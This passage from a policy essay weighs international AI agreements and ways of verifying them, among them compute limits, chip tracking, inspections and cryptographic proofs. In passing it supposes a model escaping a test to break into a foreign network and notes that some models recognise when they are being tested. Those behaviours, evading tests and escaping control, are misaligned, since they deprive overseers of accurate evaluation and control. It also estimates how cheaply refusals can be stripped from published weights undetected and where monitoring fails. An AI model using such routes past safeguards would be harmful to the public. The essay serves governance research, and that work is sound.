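A country that leads in AI could transfer safety techniques, compute or access to its models instead of money. Safety techniques have an advantage over cash because they can make the recipient want to be more careful. Suppose A gives C a technique that halves C's cost per unit of effort. C's ceiling rises from 0.69 to 1.39, and the probability of success rises from 0.50 to 0.75. A gains 4.31, B 1.81 and C 0.50. C has no reason to return to its old level, so A does not have to enforce anything.

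The United States followed the same logic when it shared the design of Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive information about weapons. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from the rest of the technology. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models easier to control but also more useful.

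Bucknall and colleagues identify several dangers of working with a rival on safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help the rival more than the leader. It might reveal secrets, especially in tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons. A participant might also hide a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification and common protocols better suited to cooperation between rivals.

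Compute is a more attractive incentive for many states, but it directly raises the recipient's capability. In the race model with public capabilities and an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If it gave the runner-up enough compute to narrow the gap to 0.4, the chance would rise to 60%. Giving the same compute to a state too far behind to threaten the leader would not raise the risk in the model.

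The leader could ask for a concession that offsets this effect. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing, meaning both sides prefer keeping it to breaking it. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that has nearly caught up would have to give up a real chance of winning, while a leader that is far ahead has less reason to offer anything.

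Access to a hosted model or rented compute suits a continuing bargain better than a shipment of chips, because the provider can cut it off if the recipient breaks its promises. The recipient might still distil the model, so the provider would have to limit and monitor its use. The power to cut off access also makes the offer less valuable, because a state that gave up a technology in return would want some assurance that its access would not end suddenly, as it did for Project Glasswing's foreign partners in June 2026.

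## Who would take part and what they would promise

An agreement between two governments is easier to negotiate than one among 190, but it leaves more developers outside. What the members promise matters as much as who they are. A treaty signed by every state would hardly affect attackers if it still let companies publish the weights of capable models. Two states could hinder attackers much more if their companies made the best open-weight models and both agreed to limit what those companies publish.

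### The United States and China

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), the talks planned for that month were the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration.

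The US and China each published a list of what they had agreed. The American version, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI of any kind. Stan reports that both leaders adopted this term, but the Chinese version, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), still uses "AI". The two texts are otherwise nearly identical on this point.

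The American text does not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. A channel like this would be most useful after an accident. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, Chinese officials might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government unless someone told them it was an accident.

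Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but what they agreed about AI is known only from each side's account. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called on the two countries to coordinate more, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to China's account in Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026).

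The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Earlier in the same interview he said "any military decisions", which is much broader. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

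| Commitment | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | Both governments' written lists, September |
| A communication channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written lists, September |
| A military memorandum on crisis communication, to be concluded "as soon as possible" | China's written list, September |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump's account, November |
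| Keeping AI under human control | China's account of what Xi said, November |
| A human involved in major military operations | Bessent's account, November |

None of this gives developers new duties or stops companies from publishing weights. The military understanding might stop an AI system from starting a war by itself, but it would not stop a government from using AI in an attack, because a person would give the order.

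The Trump administration also opposes going much further. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same disagreement between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen.

### A coalition that controls the chips

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a draft treaty much stricter than anything the two governments have discussed. It is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it is safe to do so, which could take decades.

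The United States and China would lead the coalition and try to bring in nearly every other state. They would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could later admit others. A technical body would run the system day to day, but either country could veto its decisions. The body's director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

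The main limits apply to training compute, measured in operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ on further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

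The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The computing limits are low even by 2025 standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. They point out that arms treaties have also set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

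The members would also find existing AI chips, track new ones, and move every large group of chips into monitored facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of 16 H100s running at half its top speed would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not easily train a large new model in secret.

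The chip limit is much less effective against further training of existing models. The same cluster could reach the 10²³ limit for such training in about five months, and removing a model's refusals takes far less computation. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so retraining a model that uses 50 billion weights at a time on 10 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/3,000 of the level at which monitoring starts.

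A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could train a model as good as DeepSeek-R1 within the 10²⁴ limit after about 15 months. If it falls tenfold a year, this would be possible after about seven months. The draft therefore bans research that would advance general AI capabilities or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the ban could be narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

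The training limits apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. They would prevent new dangerous open-weight models but would not affect those already released. The memory limit would make the largest of these harder to run outside monitored facilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes that 16 H100s hold, so running it at full speed would normally require a monitored facility. Smaller models would still fit on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues write that if an existing model were dangerous to run, governments would also need controls on inference, which would be more invasive.

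States outside the coalition could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of these states tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members would not have to prove what a developer intended.

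Scher and colleagues propose to reach this agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build confidence. The restrictions would end when the danger had passed. They suggest several conditions for this:

- researchers have solved problems in controlling AI successfully for years, and agree on methods that would work for superintelligence;
- strong protections exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems;
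- further development takes place in a cautious project under worldwide monitoring.

World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Because the council needs consensus to act, neither the United States nor China could lift the restrictions alone. Either country could tighten them alone for at most 30 days, even if better algorithms had made the old limits useless.

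The draft has a clear answer to the problem of the least cautious developer but little political support, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, that the United States has no incentive to let a treaty constrain its AI industry when it could regulate that industry at home. They also think China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, but the draft requires American inspectors to approve each significant Chinese training run.

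### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Scher and colleagues modelled parts of their draft on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly because nuclear technology has few suppliers. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992, its members have generally sold reactors and fuel to states without nuclear weapons only if those states accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. A state that wants a bomb can refuse to sign the treaty, but it then has trouble buying what it needs.

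AI chips offer a similar opportunity because the best ones depend on so few companies, including Nvidia, Taiwan's TSMC, and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines that TSMC uses. A coalition with these suppliers on its side could impose conditions on developers everywhere, including those whose governments would rather not regulate them. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT because of its disputed status, but it accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

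The nuclear comparison is weaker for finished models. A thief who copies a model's weights can make any number of copies, whereas one who steals a warhead needs more plutonium or enriched uranium to build another. Nuclear states also have strong reasons to keep their weapons to themselves, while an AI company may publish its weights to attract customers.

The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed fairly little since 1945. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If better algorithms reduce that number threefold each year, after about eight years a developer could train the model in the same time with 16 chips. If the reduction is tenfold each year, this would take less than four years. Restricting sales of large clusters would then no longer let suppliers control who trains such a model.

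The NPT has not worked perfectly either. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and then tested one. The treaty is still valuable because each additional nuclear state adds some danger, and deterrence has so far restrained the states that have the bomb. For an AI danger that follows the weakest-link rule, four states outside an agreement could undo most of its benefit, especially if one of them published its model weights.

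### What smaller states would lose

Under MIRI's draft, a small state would have to obey the same limits as the United States and China but would have no vote on them. The council could invite selected states to join its discussions. Members would get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while a state that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips. Many governments would probably sign reluctantly under those terms.

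Wilkinson and colleagues report that many developing countries care more about getting access to AI than about writing their own rules for it. They describe similar anxiety about access among middle powers, which have some international influence but far less AI capacity than the United States or China, and think this anxiety makes these countries less keen on strict governance. The United States and China can also use access to win allies. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

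Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that middle powers cannot steer American or Chinese AI development and should stop trying. The European Union's AI Act binds foreign companies that sell in Europe, but Leicht expects that a company that finds a rule too burdensome will get the US government to take its side. Foreign campaigns to constrain American companies may also make American politicians more hostile to treaties.

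Leicht would rather these countries focus on their own defences and economies. That would help them more against hacking than against an accident at a foreign developer.

Leicht also acknowledges that some middle powers have considerable leverage because of their important positions in the chip supply chain. Using it to halt AI development would ruin their economies, but they might try if AI threatened them badly enough. A coalition that relies on chip controls therefore needs the cooperation of the Netherlands or Taiwan more than that of a hundred states with no part in making chips.

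### A slower pace among leading developers

Some people at AI companies want governments to slow frontier AI development rather than stop it. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

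In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he thinks that regulation would require cooperation with China, but that the United States should also prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether that cooperation would be on equal terms.

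Both governments at first suspected a trick. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of "fearmongering" to help the United States. The accusations contradict each other about who would gain, but they show why a proposal from one country's leading company is a difficult starting point for an international agreement.

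In November, Amodei outlined legislation for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, whose account of the June export controls contradicted Anthropic's, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. He is partly right, because a company as large as Anthropic can afford evaluators and outside tests more easily than a new competitor can. But rules can benefit the companies that propose them and still prevent accidents. The power to block training would also mainly restrict the leading companies.

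The proposal is well suited to accidents at the frontier because it applies before release, when a company is using a new model internally. It does not directly apply to a less cautious developer abroad. It also becomes harder to sustain each time it is repeated. If an independent competitor is four months behind, one 90-day wait leaves the leader about a month ahead, and a second lets the competitor overtake it. Even two 60-day waits use up the whole lead. To delay several generations of models, the leading companies would therefore need their foreign competitors to wait too.

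### Minimum rules for nearly every state

An agreement might attract more members if it covered only a few dangers that almost every government fears. In May 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) takes this as a sign that even the two main rivals are beginning to agree.

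Such a protocol would start with two members, but its aim would interest every state. It would also conflict with open weights, because two governments can't keep a model from terrorists while letting its developer put it online for anyone to download. If "most advanced" covered only frontier models, the protocol could leave out the open-weight models that attackers can already get, which are some months behind. China's written list of outcomes from September does not mention the protocol.

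The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes a wider agreement in *The Essential Convergence*, which it planned to launch in Geneva in July 2026. It addresses four risks:

- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems;
- help with biological and chemical weapons;
- manipulation of people on a large scale;
- highly autonomous systems that their operators can't reliably control.

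GCSP, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officials, says the compact would apply to models that are trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations and are far more capable than earlier models. Developers would test these models for dangerous capabilities before release and report serious incidents, such as the theft of weights, within about 72 hours. National rules already include parts of this. For example, South Korea uses a reference point of about 10²⁶ operations, and New York has a reporting window of about 72 hours.

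The compact's threshold is at least 100 times higher than the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, so it would affect far fewer developers and should be easier to accept. But it would mainly cover the leading developers. A follower that reproduces last year's frontier capability with a tenth of the compute could fall below the threshold, and its model would no longer be well beyond earlier ones. To cover the follower, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for capabilities they already know to be dangerous. A regular review, which the Strategic Foresight Group recommends, could do this only if its purpose were to keep covering those capabilities as they spread, rather than to keep up with the frontier.

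A duty to test also achieves little without a rule about what happens after the test. Moonshot tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, removed some training material, and published a model that still solved 81% of the tasks. A developer could do the same under the compact and still keep its promise to test before release.

James Lewis doubts that even narrow agreements are realistic. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that states must first perceive the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that they need to deal with it. He wrote in late August that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. China agreed to a regular dialogue less than four weeks later, but it has not agreed to any limits.

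Lewis also warns that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional weapons, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A compute threshold could work the same way. American companies have more chips, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations might bind them while leaving out Chinese developers that reach similar results with less compute.

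Biological weapons are particularly hard to control because the same knowledge and equipment have peaceful uses. Lewis recalls that earlier control efforts considered restricting breweries, whose equipment can also produce biological agents. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after misreading the evidence that it was making weapons. Most accounts of the attack involve a suspected nerve agent, which is a chemical weapon, but it still shows how easily outsiders can misjudge a factory. A rule about AI would face the same difficulty, since a model that helps design vaccines needs a lot of information about viruses.

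Lewis also believes that biological weapons are hard to use and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to the view that practical difficulties remain. But these problems did not deter Japan from using biological weapons in China during the Second World War, or the sender of the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Lewis's brief list of past attacks leaves out both cases.

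The United Nations has the widest membership but the least enforcement power. Its work on AI includes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and campaigners at the UN have called for "red lines" that no developer may cross. Leicht sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Lewis thinks the UN is the wrong place to start, because each additional participant makes agreement harder. The scientific panel may still help meet Lewis's first condition, a shared perception of the threat, since governments are more likely to agree about the threat if they accept the same evidence.

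### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles will end the deadlock. They think rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction unacceptable. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new bank regulations. Wilkinson and colleagues do not want a crisis, and they warn that governments may respond badly to one, as many did to Covid-19. They therefore recommend preparing treaty texts and institutions in advance.

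The events of 2026 fit this theory only loosely. OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, and the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel in September. But Trump and Xi had already discussed AI regulation in May, and Reuters reported the plan for formal talks on the day of OpenAI's disclosure. The incidents may have made the talks more urgent, but did not prompt them.

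Waiting is also a poor strategy for dangers that might leave no chance to recover. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should stop well before that point. Even if people survived a crisis, controls on training could come too late if the model responsible had already spread. Preparing a treaty in advance makes sense under both Wilkinson and colleagues' view and MIRI's, because governments may have only a short time to adopt it.

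### Which developers each design reaches

| Design | Members | Published weights | Developers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two governments | Not covered | Unaffected |
| MIRI's draft treaty | The United States, China and as many others as possible | Limits on training new models; old copies remain | No new AI chips; sanctions, then disruption |
| Amodei's proposal | Frontier companies under national law | Covered only if the developer is at the frontier | Unaffected unless other countries follow |
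| Bessent's protocol | Two governments | Would have to restrict them to work | Unclear |
| Strategic Foresight Group compact | Any willing state | Testing before release, for frontier models | No penalty that GCSP mentions |

Only MIRI's draft has a means of stopping an unwilling developer in a state that has not joined. It works best on capabilities that nobody has reached yet and that take many chips to train. The other proposals mostly apply to the leading developers, even when membership is nearly universal, because whether a model is covered depends on how advanced it is. This is reasonable for preventing accidents at the frontier, but not for preventing misuse of capabilities that have already spread.

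For hacking, a much smaller agreement could cover the least cautious developers for a while. The best open-weight models in late 2026 came from China, and the next best from the United States. If both governments capped the tested hacking ability of any model whose weights a company may publish, the rule would cover the developers who matter most now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the closest developers outside the two countries were probably a couple of years behind in 2025. That estimate is about the frontier, so developers elsewhere might match today's open-weight models sooner.

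Moonshot's policy of keeping its open-weight models behind frontier models in hacking ability is a voluntary version of such a rule. A fixed limit would be stricter, because Moonshot's policy lets open-weight models improve whenever the frontier does. China would give up more at first, because its companies depend more on open weights to compete abroad. It would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. A limit on publication would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Both governments would also have to trust the tests.

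## How compliance could be checked

A cap on the hacking ability of published models would be one of the easier promises to check. Once a company puts a model's weights online, any government can download them and run its own tests without asking to see anything secret. But failing a test after publication is too late, so the two governments would have to test each model beforehand. There is some precedent for this, since British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights.

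Other promises need quite different evidence:

| Promise | Useful evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a compute limit | Counts of chips, records of what they ran | Chips that nobody has counted |
| No publication of dangerous weights | Tests before release | Leaks, and disagreement about the tests |
| Adequate security for weights | Inspections, trial break-ins | A successful thief may leave no trace |
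| No research that advances the frontier | Interviews, code reviews, whistleblowers | Experiments that need only a few chips |
| A human involved in every major military operation | Military procedures and logs | No army would show these to a rival |

Some of these promises are too vague to check. Two governments could promise "adequate security" in good faith and mean different things by it. They would do better to promise that every leading developer will meet a specific level on RAND's five-level security scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering company that works on verification tools, recommends narrow claims like this. Even a narrow claim about security is risky to check, because an inspector who reports a weakness to a rival government also tells it how to steal the weights.

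### How many chips a large training run needs

Compute limits are easier to check than most other promises because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips, which come from very few factories. The size of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the run uses, and the length of the run.

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and the run uses 40% of that. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations takes

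10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds

or about 289,000 chip-days. That is 29 days on 10,000 chips. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes 29 days on 1,000 chips. A patient developer needs far fewer:

| Size of run | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 793 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 79 |
| 10²³ operations | 100 | 8 |

Inspectors also have more time to find a slow run, and the model may be out of date by the time it is finished. Still, an agreement that required monitoring only of sites able to finish a forbidden run in a month would miss many that could finish one in a year.

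If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold to tenfold a year, governments would have to lower the limit tenfold every one to two years to keep that capability out of reach. Each time, inspectors would have to start watching sites a tenth of the size, and there can be many more of these. A million chips can fill at most 100 sites of 10,000 chips, but 1,000 sites of 1,000 or 10,000 sites of 100. For comparison, New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 18 inspections a year.

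### From the factory to the data centre

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training runs after they happen. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and inspectors could retrieve the snapshot later. The developer would keep enough records to prove how it had produced those weights. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile unregistered chips.

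Under the 2025 draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring that could be built into them. As monitoring improved, the chips could be used for more kinds of work with fewer inspections.

Under either design, checking would start at the factory, where inspectors could record each chip before it leaves. Arms inspectors did something similar under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

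Chips already in use are harder to count. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at short notice. The count has to be very accurate. If inspectors lose track of 1% of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, losing track of 0.1% would be enough.

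Governments would then register the owner of each chip and require owners to declare their data centres. The register would have to record every sale, and someone would have to confirm that chips reported as scrapped no longer work. Rivals could compare the declarations with satellite pictures and electricity use, at least for large sites. Ten thousand H100s draw up to seven megawatts, not counting cooling, but a hundred draw only about 70 kilowatts, less than a large supermarket uses.

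Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. Thousands of chips training a large model exchange data constantly, whereas a company can serve a finished model from many small groups of chips that send little to one another. Devices that tap the network or measure power use might therefore reveal an undeclared training run. But training and ordinary use have become harder to tell apart. When a model learns by trial and error, much of the work is running it on tasks and scoring the results, which looks a lot like serving customers. Amodo also describes proofs of secure erasure, which let an owner show that nothing remains in a chip's memory.

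Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a developer secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 registered chips for a forbidden run, and each of those chips kept a record of it that the developer could not erase. A random check has a 1% chance of picking one of those chips, so 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run used only 100 chips, 300 checks would have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Lowering the limit on the size of permitted runs would therefore require more checks at each site, as well as inspections at more sites.

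Monitoring would also raise false alarms. If it flagged 99% of forbidden runs and 1% of legitimate ones, then in a year with 10,000 legitimate runs and one forbidden run, inspectors would get about 100 false alarms and probably one real one. An agreement would not last long if each alarm led to a public accusation. The parties would need somewhere to ask questions in private. The United States and the Soviet Union used the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in 1972 to discuss compliance with their first treaties on nuclear missiles.

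If the answers didn't satisfy the other side, it could demand a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever used this right. Governments may be reluctant to use a procedure that amounts to accusing another state of cheating, so an AI agreement would probably need routine visits too.

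### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers published on 24 November, discusses three complementary approaches to verification. Broadly, oversight-based verification relies on people with access to a developer's staff and records, proof-based verification on evidence that a rival can check mathematically, and infrastructure-based verification on the chips, the data centres and the equipment that monitors them. The methods differ in how much they reveal and, according to Shih and colleagues, in how mature they are.

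| Approach | Maturity | What a rival learns | Arms-control precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Usable now | Potentially a lot, including matters outside the agreement | Interviews with staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Proof | Practical for small computations, expensive for large models | Little beyond the answer | Devices that hid a warhead's design while checking it |
| Infrastructure | Satellites and chip counts usable now; monitors of chip use still in development | The size and layout of data centres, and perhaps the type of work | Factory monitoring at Votkinsk |

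AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make it extremely difficult to carry out an unapproved training run unnoticed if they worked alongside employees, questioned them, examined the hardware and read digital records. None of this needs new technology. However, an inspector who understands a training run well enough to judge it may also learn how to copy it.

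Letting developers report on themselves is a cheaper form of oversight. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China have each introduced rules or initiatives for self-reporting, but that it does not replace outside verification. Inspectors could still compare these reports with what they find.

Proof-based methods are meant to check compliance while revealing fewer secrets. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that it used the right program and the right data, without revealing the data. For example, an AI developer could publish a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and later prove that a model with this fingerprint had scored below an agreed limit on a hacking test. A rival would learn the score but not the weights.

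In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong supports this approach and tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. This suggests some Chinese interest in the idea, though an academic's article does not show what the government would accept.

A proof covers only the model the developer chose to submit, so it cannot show that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere. Proofs therefore need to be combined with a count of chips. Proving anything about a very large model has also usually taken far more computation than running it.

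Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed equipment to measure a sealed container and show only whether the plutonium inside met certain criteria. They never used it under a treaty.

For infrastructure, the hard part is allowing some work while forbidding the rest. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for this are not ready. An agreement to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed shut. Data centres could reopen for permitted work once the tools were ready.

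*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, reaches a more optimistic conclusion despite deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, and could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

These views are compatible. A government can check today that a building is using almost no electricity, but checking that a busy data centre is only answering customers' questions would be much harder. Shutting the data centres would cut off hospitals and companies that rely on finished models, so a pause would be far more disruptive if it were agreed before there are tools to check what a running data centre is doing.

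Rivals also have to trust the equipment. China would worry that an American monitor was spying on its data centres, and the United States would worry that a Chinese one was giving false readings. The two sides could agree on a design and build several identical devices. The host would pick one at random to take apart, and the inspectors would install another. Someone who tampered with one device could not know whether it would be taken apart or installed, though a very well-hidden flaw could still go unnoticed.

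### Methods that do not depend on chips

Compute limits become less effective as researchers find better training methods, which is why MIRI's draft also bans some research. Such research can require very few chips. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret project will probably need more chips eventually.

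Scher describes 28 methods for checking compliance with a ban on research, many of which rely on people. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find secret projects. A whistleblower could get asylum for their family as well as a reward. A US programme pays people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

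Large projects are much more exposed to whistleblowers than small ones. If each member of a project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of being reported that year, and one with ten people has about a 10% chance. Scher expects AI systems to do much more of the research in future, so a secret project might need fewer people. Its AI systems would not report it unless someone had designed them to, but the project would still need chips.

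Inspectors could also interview researchers, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. They could search offices and computers under a warrant from an international judge whom the host country had accepted. Researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and results, so a search might well find evidence. Lie detectors are a weaker option because scientists have not established that they are reliable, although the CIA requires its staff to take them.

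Companies that declare their work can be checked more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an AI agreement could similarly place auditors in leading companies. Scher also suggests using an AI system to read all of a company's code and tell the inspectors only about possible violations. This would protect most of the company's secrets, but inspectors would have to make sure the company had submitted all of its code and nobody had tricked the AI system. A cheaper option is to have several employees from different divisions sign statements that no banned research is under way, though this would do little against a determined state.

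Checks on people and checks on chips support each other. A secret project might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips and then want to use it on a large cluster. Inspectors who review the training code on every large cluster can look for undeclared methods. They could also test new models for capability gains that the declared training does not explain. Such a gain would justify an investigation but would not prove cheating, because researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well and some models recognise when they are being tested.

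A ban would probably discourage a lot of research even if enforcement were imperfect. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. Monitoring researchers also carries serious risks, because a government could use the same powers to suppress legitimate science or persecute its opponents. Scher remains uncertain how easy a ban on research would be to verify.

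### What inspectors cannot undo or easily see

If a company publishes weights that it promised to keep private, other governments will probably know within hours. They can penalise the company, but they cannot recover the copies. If a developer promises to delete a model, it can erase a file in front of inspectors but cannot prove that the file was the only copy.

Small modifications to a model are very hard to detect. In the earlier example, retraining a published model to remove its refusals took about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. At the speed used above, that is about two chip-hours, compared with nearly seven million chip-hours for a run of 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors looking for large training runs would have no reason to notice the retraining, and the person doing it would not need a data centre.

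Ordinary use is hard to check because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. A company can screen requests to its own service. Scher considers doing this on all monitored chips, but points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all chips. It would also mean scanning an enormous number of private conversations. Governments would be especially unwilling to accept it on military networks, where a rival would most like to see what the models were doing.

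### Evaluators inside the companies

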